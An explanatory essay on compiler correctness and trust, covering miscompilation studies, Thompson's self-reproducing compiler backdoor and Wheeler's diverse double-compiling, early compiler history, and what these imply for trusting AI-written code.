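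Developers can check the machine code for timing leaks. According to *FreeSBee* (2026), a paper on compiling constant-time programs, checks on source code are useful only under strong assumptions about the compiler, while checks on the binary also catch leaks that the compiler introduced. The paper's evaluation combines a tool that calculates the fastest and slowest possible running times with statistical tests of measured times. The calculation is only as accurate as the tool's model of the processor. Developers must also repeat the work for each new binary, and somebody has to know in advance that timing matters.

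Another practice, which needs less foresight, is to compile the program with several compilers at several optimisation levels, run every version on the same inputs and compare the results. If the program should always give the same output for the same input, a difference is a strong sign of trouble, though it does not show whether the fault lies in the program or in one of the compilers. Programs that depend on the clock or on the order of threads differ anyway, and harmless rounding differences raise false alarms. Matching results are weaker evidence that the program is correct, because a wrong formula gives the same wrong answer under every compiler, and the time bombs in Postgres would go unnoticed until some compiler began to delete them.

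## When the compiler itself is at fault

When two builds of a program disagree, the fault may lie in the program or in a compiler. A miscompilation is a compiler fault in which the compiler silently translates a valid program into one that does something else. It can take very little to trigger one:

```c
int bigger(void) {
    signed char a = 1;
    unsigned char b = 255;
    return a > b;
}
```

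*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports a fault in the gcc included with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1, found with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The fault affected a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255. C converts both values to `int` before comparing them, so the function should return 0, but this gcc compiled it to return 1 at every optimisation level. Ubuntu's version carried many patches, and the original gcc did not have the fault.

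### Testing without knowing the answer

Nobody knows in advance what a long random program should print. A tester therefore has no oracle, meaning no independent way to decide whether the output is right. Differential testing avoids the problem by comparing builds, as developers can do with their own programs, but here the compilers are under test:

1. Csmith writes a random program that ends by printing a checksum of its global variables.
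2. The tester builds it with several compilers or optimisation levels and compares the checksums.
3. If one checksum differs from the rest, the compiler that produced it is the suspect. The tester cuts the program down to a few lines and checks them against the C standard.

Comparing compilers this way works only if the test program has exactly one meaning. If it contains undefined behaviour, two correct compilers may produce different results. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, and most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code exist to avoid them. Csmith gives variables a value where it declares them, forces array indexes into range, and puts arithmetic inside small functions that test for overflow first. The team found that the checks in several existing safe-arithmetic libraries themselves performed undefined operations.

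The vote in step 3 could also go wrong if most of the compilers made the same mistake. This was a reasonable fear, because Knight and Leveson had shown in the 1980s that programmers working separately from one specification tend to fail on the same inputs. (The same worry arises when one AI model checks another's code.) But Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most compiler faults are in steps that work on the compiler's internal form of the program, which differs from one compiler to another.

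### What Csmith found

Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of eleven compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. The five commercial compilers each did both within a few hours of testing. Of the 281 bugs reported in gcc and LLVM, 95 were miscompilations, and in the rest the compiler crashed or gave up. A crash is much less dangerous than a miscompilation because the programmer finds out about it.

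Eleven of the miscompilations in gcc and LLVM appeared even with optimisation turned off (`-O0`). Ordinary programs could also trigger some of the bugs, and application developers independently reported at least eight of the same miscompilations. gcc's developers gave 25 of the bugs the highest priority, which holds up a release.

Most often the compiler had a sound optimisation and a faulty test for when to apply it. For example, LLVM may shorten

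```c
(x == c1) || (x < c2)
```

to `x < c2` when the constant `c1` is less than `c2`, because any `x` equal to `c1` is then below `c2` anyway. For the constants 0 and −3 the rule does not apply. But LLVM compared the constants as unsigned numbers, and −3 read as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,293. The test passed, LLVM shortened the condition to `x < -3`, and the compiled program got the wrong answer when `x` was 0.

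The compilers' own test suites ran most of the compilers' code but still missed these bugs. Gcc's suite ran 75.1% of gcc's lines, and adding 10,000 random programs raised that to only 75.6%. The random programs found faults mostly by running already-tested lines with unusual combinations of values.

Csmith found six miscompilations in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output keeps the meaning of the source, but all were in the front end, which the proof did not then cover. In one, CompCert compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)` to give 0 instead of 1. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, which turns the instructions into binary form, rejected the oversized numbers, as CompCert's developer had expected.

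The developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Csmith had found no miscompilation in the development version after about six years of processor time, a result no other compiler in the study matched. A clean record after repairs is weak evidence, for reasons that also apply to gcc and Clang. The better evidence is that Csmith found bugs in the optimisers of all the other compilers but never in CompCert's.

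### Two million random programs

Regehr, a member of the Csmith team, later returned to CompCert and ran a million random programs through it and through development versions of gcc and Clang. One program exposed a miscompilation in gcc, which its developers quickly fixed. CompCert and Clang made no detectable mistakes. A few weeks later he ran another million programs through the three compilers, this time with a newer CompCert and a lot of inlining, an optimisation that is difficult to prove correct. None of the three failed.

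This is an impressive record, but Regehr had switched off optimisation in gcc and Clang. He expected them to miscompile a few programs in a million with optimisation on. The runs are therefore little evidence of how reliable the compilers are for the release builds that most people use.

The sample also makes all three compilers look more reliable than they are, because their developers had spent years fixing the bugs that Csmith found. Suppose a compiler has 100 faults, of which Csmith's programs can trigger 60. Once the developers fix those 60, the failure rate on Csmith's programs drops to zero, but a program that triggers one of the other 40 is no safer than before. The 2011 version of Csmith was certain to miss some faults, because it generated no floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion, unions, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation. Such a run, however large, can put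 an upper limit on the failure rate only for programs like those in the sample.

The 2011 results show how quickly repairs can change the measured miscompilation rate. LLVM 2.6 miscompiled about 2,500 of a million random programs, version 2.7 about 300, and version 2.8 only 2. Throughout that period, LLVM's developers had been fixing bugs reported from Csmith's tests. The compiler certainly improved, but these figures don't show how much it improved for programs unlike those Csmith generates.

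### Recent compiler bugs

*FeatureFuzz* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left Csmith out of its comparison of testing tools because Csmith had reached "apparent saturation" on recent versions of gcc and LLVM, meaning that it seemed to have few bugs left to find in them. The paper's own tool uses old bugs to create new test programs. A language model read 18,158 gcc bug reports and extracted short descriptions of what had triggered the bugs, such as a value that a loop recomputes without changing and the program uses after the loop. The tool combines several descriptions, and another model writes a program that fits them all.

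In 72 hours on gcc 15 and LLVM 21, FeatureFuzz produced 122 bug reports, of which developers confirmed 106. The tool looks for compiler crashes and does not check the output of compiled programs, so this count is not comparable with a count of miscompilations. Only 48 of the 122 reports came from programs that compile, and 58 of the bugs appeared only in compilers built with extra internal checks. Crashes matter most on servers that automatically compile code from strangers. Nine of the bugs corrupted the compiler's own memory, which an attacker might be able to exploit to take over such a server.

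CISB-Bench, the collection of small C programs from gcc and LLVM bug reports, covers more kinds of harm. For each of its 280 compiler-introduced security bugs, Pradhan and colleagues required that the compiler caused or enabled the failure, that its action changed the program's behaviour or removed a protection the programmer had asked for, and that the change affected security. In one bug, Clang checked an out-of-bounds access written as `p->array[size]` but omitted the check when the program first took the address of the same element and then read through that pointer.

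The 280 bugs are varied, and include 44 memory-safety errors, 28 lost run-time protections and 8 cases of mishandled secrets. They don't show how common such bugs are, because the team started from 35,711 reports, set aside most of them for lack of a usable C program, and reviewed only the programs that both a keyword search and a language model had picked out. Several programs may also come from one report. The two reviewers, both undergraduates, disagreed on 60 of the 429 programs before a doctoral researcher settled the labels.

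*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) reports that LLVM's developers fixed at least 124 miscompilations that could plausibly affect Rust programs between July 2024 and September 2026. Rust's compiler, rustc, relies on LLVM for most of its optimisation. The total is slightly more than one a week, in one of the most heavily tested compilers in the world. It counts only faults that were found and fixed, and doesn't measure how many programs each one damaged.

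### A valid proof of the wrong program

Tan and colleagues studied zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a short mathematical proof that it ran correctly. Others can check the proof without rerunning the program. Blockchain projects use these machines to settle transactions, so one wrong answer can be expensive. But the proof covers only the compiled binary. If the compiler mistranslates the source code, the machine can work perfectly and still produce a valid proof of a result that the source would never have given.

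They collected 88 known miscompilations in rustc and LLVM, each with a Rust program that triggers it. For each one they built two compilers that differed only in whether they had the fix, compiled the program with both, and ran the results on two such machines, SP1 and Jolt. On SP1, 48 of the 88 made the program output a wrong answer, and on Jolt 46 did. Generating proofs takes a lot of computation, and they skipped it because a proof attests to whatever the machine executed. Many of the other bugs had no effect because they involve processor instructions that these machines lack.

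The team also compiled 13 real programs from ten SP1 projects with each pair of compilers, because programs written to trigger a bug reveal little about its effect on ordinary ones. Of 552 combinations of program and bug, 447 produced identical binaries, so no input could have exposed the bug. In 9, the binaries differed only in layout. In the remaining 96, the binaries gave the same output on every input tried, which is weaker evidence because the inputs may have missed a difference. Accidental damage therefore looks rare. Tan and colleagues cite a similar result from Marcozzi and colleagues, who found in 2019 that known compiler bugs seldom changed the behaviour of Debian packages.

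The risk is greater if somebody wants the program to fail. An attacker who knows of a bug in a project's compiler can contribute a change that is correct in the source but that the compiler translates wrongly. An AI agent looked for such changes in 20 projects and found 12, spread across 11 of the projects, at a typical cost of about $40 per project. Four of the changes made the program output a wrong answer, and eight made it fail on a valid input.

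A reviewer could approve any of those changes, or even prove it correct, because the source contains no mistake. Projects often stay on an old compiler version, so they can remain exposed after its developers publish a fix. Turning off optimisation is not a practical defence here, because unoptimised code generally executes more instructions, and proving a program's execution takes more computation as that number grows. Tan and colleagues advise projects to track known bugs in their compiler, but this doesn't protect them from a bug that only the attacker knows.

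### Thompson's backdoor

An attacker who can alter the compiler does not need to find a bug. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described such an attack in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). The lecture credits the idea to an Air Force study of the Multics operating system. Thompson's version depends on two tricks, each harmless on its own.

The first is a program that prints its own source code. It stores only the text of its second half, as a list of characters, because a full quotation of itself would have to contain another quotation, and so on without end. The second half prints that list twice, first as a list, which recreates the first half, and then as ordinary text, which recreates the second. Such a program can include any amount of other code and reproduce that too.

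The second trick depends on a C compiler usually being a C program itself, compiled by an earlier version of itself. In C source, `\v` stands for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. Suppose the compiler does not yet support `\v`. A developer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The installed compiler accepts `\v`, so the developer can replace the 11 in the source with `'\v'`. The source now defines `\v` as `\v`, and the number 11 is found only in the compiler binary, which copies it into the next compiler it builds.

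Thompson used the same method to pass on a backdoor:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that the compiler recognised the Unix login program and compiled it to accept an extra password of his choosing.
2. He added a second change, so that the compiler also recognised its own source and inserted both changes whenever it compiled it. The inserted code had to include a copy of itself, which is where the self-printing program comes in.
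3. He compiled the altered source with the ordinary compiler and installed the result as the official one.
4. He restored the original source.

Write $C(s)$ for the binary that compiler $C$ produces from source $s$. Let $s$ be the clean source of the compiler, $C$ the honest binary and $s^*$ the altered source. An honest compiler reproduces itself, so $C(s) = C$. Thompson's steps give

$$C(s^*) = C^*, \qquad C^*(s) = C^*.$$

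The second equation shows why reading the source cannot reveal the backdoor. The source on the disk, $s$, is clean, and an uncorrupted compiler would build another uncorrupted compiler from it. The altered source $s^*$ was needed only once and no longer exists. Recompiling everything from source does not help, because the corrupted binary does the recompiling. The login program's source is also clean, but its binary accepts Thompson's password.

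Thompson anticipated that a suspicious user might read the compiler's machine code instead. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (David Wheeler, 2010; first published in 2005) reports that Thompson also corrupted the disassembler, the tool that displays machine code in readable form, so that it hid the backdoor. Thompson pointed out that an attacker could use the assembler or the processor's microcode in the same way, and that the lower the level, the harder the backdoor would be to find.

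Thompson actually used the attack on another group at Bell Labs. In 2023 he sent the code to the programmer Russ Cox, whose *trusting trust code* (Cox, 2023) announced an annotated copy and a simulator that can run it on 1970s Unix. Accounts differ on whether the victims noticed. Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected the attack. thaliaarchi's *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes that draws on online discussions, says that somebody noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. If so, Thompson had made a small mistake that left $C^*(s)$ slightly different from $C^*$.

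### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same binary, bit for bit. Outsiders can then check a vendor's binary by building their own copy and comparing the two. If somebody replaced the vendor's binary after compilation, the copies will differ.

The check requires compilation to be deterministic, so timestamps, random numbers and the order in which threads run must not affect the output. The vendor must also have recorded the compiler version, every option and every library. Wheeler's (2009) doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that organisations often had not kept enough information to rebuild their own binaries. Somebody must also do the comparison, but Tanglao (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, quotes Cox's remark that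 "approximately no one" checks distributed binaries against their source, even for open-source systems such as Linux.

Thompson's backdoor defeats the check because the outsider rebuilds the compiler with the corrupted one. Since $C^*(s) = C^*$, the two copies match. Only a mistake like the extra byte would reveal the backdoor.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's answer is to bring in a second compiler $T$, preferably one that other people wrote independently. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short posting in 1998, and Wheeler worked out its assumptions, proved it with the help of an automated theorem prover and tried it. In the simplest case, where the compiler under test compiled its own source, the method has three steps:

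1. Compile the compiler's source $s$ with $T$, which gives a new compiler $X = T(s)$.
2. Compile $s$ again with $X$, which gives $X(s)$.
3. Compare $X(s)$, bit for bit, with the compiler under test.

The new compiler $X$ will normally have very different machine code from the compiler under test, because $T$ generated it, and it may be much slower. But $X$ was built from $s$, so it does what $s$ describes, as does an uncorrupted $C$. Both must therefore produce the same output from the same input, so $X(s) = C(s) = C$. If the compiler under test is the corrupted $C^*$, then $X(s)$ is still the uncorrupted $C$, and the two don't match. $C^*$ can't affect this result because it never runs.

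If an older version built the compiler under test, the first step uses that older version's source instead. Either way the method rests on several assumptions:

- $T$, the machine it runs on and the comparison tool contain no code that reacts to this particular compiler's source. $T$ may have other faults, or even other backdoors, so long as they do not affect the result.
- $T$ gives the source the meaning its authors intended. If the source uses a non-standard extension or relies on undefined behaviour, $T$ must treat it in the same way.
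- The compiler is deterministic, and the tester has reproduced the options, libraries and other inputs of the original build.
- The tester has genuine copies of the source and of the binary that people actually use.

The first assumption is much weaker than general trust in $T$, so the test does more than replace trust in one compiler with trust in another. To defeat it, an attacker must corrupt two unrelated compilers and make both react to the same source. A tester can make this even harder by choosing a $T$ that predates the compiler under test, by writing a small one and keeping it secret, or by repeating the test with several compilers. Switching to $T$ for everyday work would lose this advantage, because the attacker would then need to corrupt only $T$.

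Knight and Leveson's finding about shared errors also does little to weaken the comparison. Two compilers might make the same ordinary mistake on the same source, which the comparison would miss, but they are very unlikely to contain the same self-copying backdoor by accident.

Wheeler tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with gcc as the second compiler, and later on gcc itself. He also tested a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The work on tcc uncovered an ordinary defect in how it converted 8-bit values. A mismatch therefore shows only that the binary does not correspond to the source or that one of the assumptions is false, and does not prove an attack.

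A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. The source may contain a backdoor in plain view, so somebody still has to read it, though reading source is far easier than reading machine code. The result also applies to only one version. An attacker could put the self-copying code into the source of version 2 and remove it from the source of version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the backdoor survives, and neither reading the source of version 3 nor an earlier test of version 1 would reveal it. Wheeler therefore recommends repeating the test for every release.

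Thompson drew a broader lesson from his attack: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, a Cambridge lecture (Khachaturov, 2026), extends the warning to AI-written code, which "no one totally created". The parallel is loose, because Thompson's backdoor was invisible in the source, while anyone can read the code an AI model writes. Wheeler's defence is harder to apply to AI models. It works because two correct compilers must turn the same source into programs that behave alike, so the final comparison has one right answer. Two AI models given the same request can write programs that behave differently and both satisfy it.

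## Why programmers stopped reading compiler output

About once a week, LLVM's developers fix a miscompilation that could affect Rust programs, yet hardly any programmers read the machine code that compilers produce. People who want to treat AI-written code the same way often appeal to history. Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, thinks programmers now arguing about AI can learn a lot from the resistance that early compilers met. How much they can learn depends on what the early doubters worried about. The people who built the first compilers said the doubters worried mostly about speed, which anyone with a computer could check by timing a program.

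### Hopper's compiler

Grace Hopper, a mathematician and naval officer, wrote A-0, usually called the first compiler, between October 1951 and May 1952. At the time, programmers kept useful routines, such as one for calculating sines, in notebooks and copied them by hand into each new program. Line numbers in every routine started at zero, so programmers also had to add an offset to each address they copied. In *Keynote Address* (1978), Hopper recalled that programmers were bad at both copying and adding. A handwritten 4 could turn into a delta, the symbol for a space, and a B into a 13. A-0 took a list of routines, fetched them from a library and joined them with the right addresses. It made no real attempt at optimisation. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Captain Grace Hopper* (1980), she explains that she watched herself put a program together and made the computer do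 what she did.

Her case for the compiler was therefore about correctness. Programmers had already tested the library routines, and she had tested the program that joined them, so the main remaining mistakes would be in the logic. People told her that computers could do only arithmetic and could not write programs, and insisted that "the only way to write an efficient program was in octal", the base-8 notation for raw machine code. She took 200 copies of her paper to a conference in Pittsburgh in May 1952 and carried about 100 home. Her group had to become salesmen to find users for A-2, a later version, and they gathered letters from customers who said it had saved them time.

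### FORTRAN had to be fast

John Backus proposed FORTRAN to his managers at IBM in late 1953 for economic reasons. Backus (1981) explains in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that programmers at a typical computer centre cost at least as much as the machine, and that debugging took a quarter to a half of the machine's time. If salaries were half of the total cost and debugging took half of the machine's time, programming and debugging together made up three quarters of the total cost.

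Programmers had good reasons to doubt that a compiler could help. Existing systems for "automatic programming" made programs run five or ten times slower. They were also clumsy and full of exceptions, though some of their promoters had credited them with "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user". The new IBM 704 would make any inefficiency more obvious. Earlier machines spent most of their time in slow floating-point subroutines, which hid inefficiency elsewhere in the program, but the 704 did floating-point arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster. Backus believed FORTRAN would be in serious danger if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones.

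Backus's team described their plans to groups of customers in late 1954 and early 1955. The customers were sceptical of nearly everything, especially the promise of efficient programs. IUCr's *The genesis of Fortran*, a first-hand account by somebody who worked near the team, reports that users of IBM's previous machine liked the language but doubted that it could produce efficient code. Professional pride also played a part. Backus wrote in *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976) that programmers had come to see themselves as a priesthood and regarded plans to open up their craft with "hostility and derision".

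FORTRAN's developers were the first people to read its compiler's output. In *Transcript of Presentation*, a talk given at a 1978 conference, Backus recalled that when fragments of compiled programs began to appear in 1956, the code was often so unlike the source that the developers suspected a mistake. They would study it carefully and find that it was correct. The output contained jumps that matched no statement in the source, and the same loop statement could produce no instructions in one program and many in another. As the compiler got better at optimising, its output became harder to check by reading.

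IBM sent its FORTRAN compiler to sites that had its 704 computer in April 1957. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) reports that users found FORTRAN programs about as fast and as long as handwritten ones. A contract programming firm that kept careful records found that each debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN. In April 1958, more than half of 26 sites surveyed were using FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. These figures come from the compiler's maker, and the firm's comparison may overstate FORTRAN's savings if the firm's programmers kept the hardest jobs for machine code. But customers could time their own programs, and they kept using FORTRAN.

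Correctness hardly comes up as an objection in these accounts, although the compiler had many faults, which customers reported by telegram, letter and telephone until late that first summer. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* also notes that early compilers were not very reliable, which made it risky to rely on the source code alone to know what a program did. Perhaps users put up with this because their own code was no better. They were already using up to half of their machine time for debugging.

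Hopper and Backus were both promoting compilers, and most of their comments about their opponents date from twenty years later. Backus himself warned against relying on such memories. For years he had said that FORTRAN's algebraic notation came from a system he saw at MIT, until one of his own letters from 1954 proved him wrong. The 1958 figures don't depend on memory, though, and neither does the team's decision to spend more than two years on an optimising compiler when simpler ones took far less time. Both also suggest that speed was the main obstacle.

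### From assembly to C

Many operating systems stayed in assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions, for longer. *The Development of the C Language* (Ritchie, 1993) describes C as a language devised for writing Unix. C was attractive because its programs were much shorter than assembly programs. According to Living Internet's *C Programming Language History*, a task that needed several pages of assembly took only a few lines in B, the language C developed from. Unix's developers rewrote most of the system in C, including the kernel in 1973.

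Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) reports that several people who build software with AI said in conversation that some of the old guard resisted C forty years ago because it gave them less control than assembly. This is plausible, but a remark made so long afterwards is poor evidence of what programmers thought at the time. C still left them a lot of control, because they could work directly with memory addresses and write the occasional routine in assembly where C wasn't good enough. They could therefore move to C without trusting the compiler with everything.

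### What supported the trust

Programmers adopted compilers for speed, but several other factors made it reasonable to stop checking the output. AI code generation shares some of those factors.

When a program gives a surprising result, a written definition of the language lets the programmer work out whether the program or the compiler is wrong. FORTRAN had a 51-page manual six months before most customers had the compiler. A definition is less useful if every manufacturer interprets it differently, as happened with COBOL, a language for business programs. The US Navy owned almost every kind of computer and wanted the same program to give the same answers on all of them. In the late 1960s it recalled Hopper to work on the problem, and a set of programs was then written to test COBOL compilers against the standard. Hopper called this the first attempt to use software to check software.

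Anyone with the same compiler version, settings and source code can also usually reproduce a compiler error. The FORTRAN team passed each report to whoever had written the relevant section of the compiler, then sent every site the correction on punched cards. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, argues that this process distinguishes compilers from AI models more than any absence of bugs does. Compiler developers can find the faulty lines, fix them and add a test that fails if the fault returns, but nobody can yet trace a bad program to particular weights in a language model (the numbers that determine its output) and correct them.

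AI companies can train a model on its past failures, and this often helps, but the training can also change the model's behaviour on requests unrelated to those failures. Developers have to test the model to find such changes. When LLVM's developers corrected the faulty comparison of 0 and −3, by contrast, they could read the new condition and work out which programs it would affect.

Users of a popular compiler benefit from the faults that other users find. By late 1958 about sixty sites were running FORTRAN, and a fault found at one led to a correction for all. AI users also share a model, but each of them gets a new program that nobody else has run. A blog post from Mechanical Orchard, a company that uses AI to modernise mainframe software, makes this point about generated code. Its author would trust an AI-written tool with tens of thousands of users about as much as other open-source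 software, but would trust a program written for one person much less. A compiled program may be just as new, but if the compiler has a fault, someone else has probably met it already and the developers may have fixed it.

Debuggers allowed programmers to investigate failures without reading machine code. A compiler can record which source line each instruction came from, and a debugger uses that record to stop the program at a chosen line and show the variables by name. Optimisation makes the record less exact, but it is usually good enough. Debuggers also work on AI-written code, because it is ordinary source code, but they can only trace machine code back to that source. No comparable record connects each line of the source to a phrase in the request, so somebody who wants to know why the program failed has to read the code or ask an AI model to do so.

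Programmers could also look at the output whenever they wanted. The FORTRAN compiler could write it in symbolic form for a programmer to alter, and IBM sent each site a listing of the entire compiler, a volume four or five inches thick. The website Compiler Explorer now shows the assembly code for whatever source a visitor types in. Its maintainer, Godbolt (2025), says in *On AI, Assembly, and the Art of Project Stewardship* that many people can get that far but then struggle to understand the assembly. They still benefit from the people who do understand it and report what they find. AI-written source is much easier to read than assembly, so people who don't read it can benefit in the same way, as long as somebody does.

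### How much a clean record proves

Mechanical Orchard's post attributes trust in compilers mainly to experience, because "they've done what we want a whole bunch of times" and nothing has gone badly wrong for a long while. On this view, experience matters more than determinism, which means always giving the same output for the same input. If so, it should be possible to say how much experience is enough.

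Suppose a tool fails on each task with probability $p$, and that one task's result tells us nothing about the next. The chance of $n$ tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the failure rate were above about $3/n$, a run of $n$ tasks would have had a more than 95% chance of including at least one failure. The $3/n$ figure is an upper bound, and the real rate may be much lower.

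| Tasks without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

With optimisation off, Clang made no detectable mistake on Regehr's first million random programs, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 per million programs of that kind. gcc failed once in the same run, so its bound is about 4.7 per million.

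If a reviewer reads 100 AI-written changes and finds nothing to correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%. At that rate, a team that accepted the next 50 changes unread would have a 78% chance of accepting at least one faulty change. For 50 programs compiled at Clang's bound, the chance of at least one fault is 0.015%. The reviewer could also have been lucky, since a tool that gets one change in 100 wrong has a 37% chance of producing 100 good ones in a row. To match the compiler's record, a reviewer would have to read a million changes without finding a fault, which would take 83 years of full-time work at ten minutes per change.

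The comparison is only rough, because a code change and a random test program are not equivalent units. Regehr could also detect failures automatically by comparing the compiled programs' outputs, while the reviewer has to rely on their own judgement. If the reviewer notices only half of all faults, they have tested only for noticeable faults, and the bound on all faults doubles to 6%.

The calculation also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. Teams try AI on small, low-risk changes first, but a hundred good changes to the text on a website are weak evidence that the next change to the payment code will be good. Compilers have this problem too, since Csmith's test programs contained no floating-point arithmetic. But a compiler translates an addition in a payroll system by the same rules as an addition in a game, so experience with one carries over to the other fairly well, whereas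 an AI model may be better at writing games than payroll systems.

Independence is also doubtful when one model makes 100 changes to one project. Suppose the changes fall into ten groups of ten near-copies, such as ten similar input forms, and each group is either entirely correct or entirely wrong. The reviewer has then seen ten independent results instead of 100, and the bound rises from 3% to 26%.

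Finally, the tool must stay the same. A programmer can keep one version of gcc for ten years, and an upgrade starts a new record. Regehr's two clean runs of CompCert don't strictly add up to two million programs, because he used a newer version for the second. Mechanical Orchard complains in its post that an AI model run as an online service "keeps changing under our feet" and comes without a list of changes, though it admits that so far the changes have mostly been improvements. A better model probably deserves more trust than the old one, but the old one's record can't be used as evidence for that. A team can avoid the problem by downloading an open-weight model and not updating it, but the team then misses the improvements.

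### The Kate test

A Mechanical Orchard post proposes a more practical standard, named after Kate Spinney, an engineer at the company. She would be happy to stop looking at AI-written code once she had spent five hours reading a lot of it without wanting to remove anything or make massive changes. One merit of this test is that an AI model could pass it. The post's author expects models to do so eventually, but was still reading every line at the time of writing.

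By the rule of three, five hours is not much evidence. At ten minutes a change, it covers 30 changes, which leaves an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, and Spinney's standard allows small corrections along the way. That standard would be a reasonable basis for no longer reading code whose failures do little harm and are easy to notice, but a poor one for code that moves money.

The test also measures whether an experienced reader likes the code, which is not the same as whether it works. The post concedes that early compilers would have failed, because their output was slow, hard to read and full of unused code. FORTRAN was an exception on speed, since its programs ran about as fast as handwritten ones. But its output was hard to read, and its own developers mistook correct code for errors. FORTRAN might well have failed the Kate test despite deserving to pass, and a neatly written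 program with a subtle mistake could pass.

Experience is also only part of the reason programmers trust compilers. Users can count a compiler's failures because the language standard defines what a failure is, and old failures stay fixed because developers can find the cause and test for it. Without these conditions, a long record of correct output would be much weaker evidence that the compiler will translate the next program correctly.

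### Who still reads machine code

Some programmers never stopped reading compiler output. DO-178C, the main guidance that regulators accept for software in civil aircraft, divides software into five levels according to how much harm a failure could do. At level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, developers must separately verify any machine code that they cannot trace directly to the source. For example, a compiler for Ada, a language common in aviation, may insert a check that an array index is in range. The check adds a branch that isn't in the source, so tests that cover every source branch might never exercise it. Instead of reading the whole binary, developers often compile samples of each construct that their coding rules allow and study what the compiler adds.

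Cryptographers inspect compiled code because even a correct compiler may turn constant-time code into code that leaks a key. They look when the code handles a secret, and they have to look again whenever the compiler, its settings or the processor changes. A compiler's good record on ordinary programs is not evidence that it avoids such leaks, because ordinary users would not notice them.

Performance engineers use a profiler to measure where a program spends its time, then look at the assembly for the few loops that matter. *Many can write faster asm than the compiler, yet don't. Why?*, a post on an online forum, describes a program that adds up five million numbers stored in a half-full table. The compiled code had to fetch them in the order given in the source, because changing the order of floating-point additions can change the rounding. The programmer knew that the empty slots contained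 zeros and that the order didn't matter, so the handwritten assembly could run straight through the table, and it was about 14 times faster.

Most programmers leave such gains alone because, according to the post, handwritten and compiled code are awkward to combine. The next build overwrites any edits to the compiler's output. One reader pointed out that the programmer could have made the same improvement in C, and the author agreed that rewriting the source is usually the first thing to try. Performance engineers therefore read the assembly but mostly change the source. The author sees a similar problem with AI-written code. A programmer can correct it by hand, but the model is likely to repeat the mistake in the same situation unless the programmer also changes the instructions.

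## What a prompt leaves undefined

A prompt, the request a person types to an AI model, is a specification, like source code. The model has to turn it into a working program, as a compiler does with source code. How much a programmer can control the model's code by changing the prompt depends on how much the prompt specifies.

A specification relates each input to the outputs it permits. Write $S(x)$ for the set of outputs permitted on input $x$. A program $P$ meets the specification if

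$$P(x) \in S(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Where $S(x)$ has several members, the implementer chooses among them.

| Outputs permitted on an input | In a C program | In a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | `2 + 2` | "Add these two whole numbers" |
| Several | `f(x(), y())`, where either call may run first | "Sort the customers by surname", when two share the name Smith |
| All | Adding 1 to the largest `int` | Almost never |

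On most inputs, a prompt leaves several behaviours acceptable, whereas undefined behaviour allows a program to do anything, but only on some inputs. Even a vague prompt rules out nearly all possible behaviours, since nobody who asks for a sorted list would accept a program that erases the disk. A prompt can also contain contradictory requirements, in which case no program can meet them all.

A request that leaves 20 independent yes-or-no questions unsettled permits $2^{20}$ programs that behave differently, which is more than a million. The user probably wants only a few of them. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, write $\mathbb{I}(d)$ for the set of programs that a description $d$ permits, and $P^*$ for the one the user intended. A description is underspecified when $\mathbb{I}(d)$ contains programs that behave differently, so a model can satisfy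 every word of $d$ and still not produce $P^*$. C programmers have the same problem. Whoever wrote a pointer check like line B wanted it to work, but the source allowed the compiler to remove it.

### One request, three programs

Trail of Bits gives the example of asking a model to "add error handling to this function". Suppose the function calculates the average of the prices in a file, with one price on each line. The model writes this, and has to decide what to do when a line isn't a number:

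```python
def average(path):
    prices = []
    for line in open(path):
        try:
            prices.append(float(line))
        except ValueError:
            ...                      # what goes here?
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

Here are three ways to fill the gap. In the second file, somebody has typed the letter O instead of the last zero.

| In place of the dots | File with 10, 20, 60 | File with 10, 20, 6O |
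|---|---|---|
| `raise ValueError("not a price: " + line)` | 30 | Stops with an error message |
| `logging.warning("skipped " + line)` | 30 | 15 |
| `return None` | 30 | `None` |

All three handle the error, and each suits a different use. Stopping is probably right for a program that sends invoices, where a wrong average costs money. Skipping the line may suit a display that must always show something. Returning `None` works if the rest of the program checks for it. If it doesn't, the program will fail elsewhere, perhaps when it multiplies `None` by a quantity.

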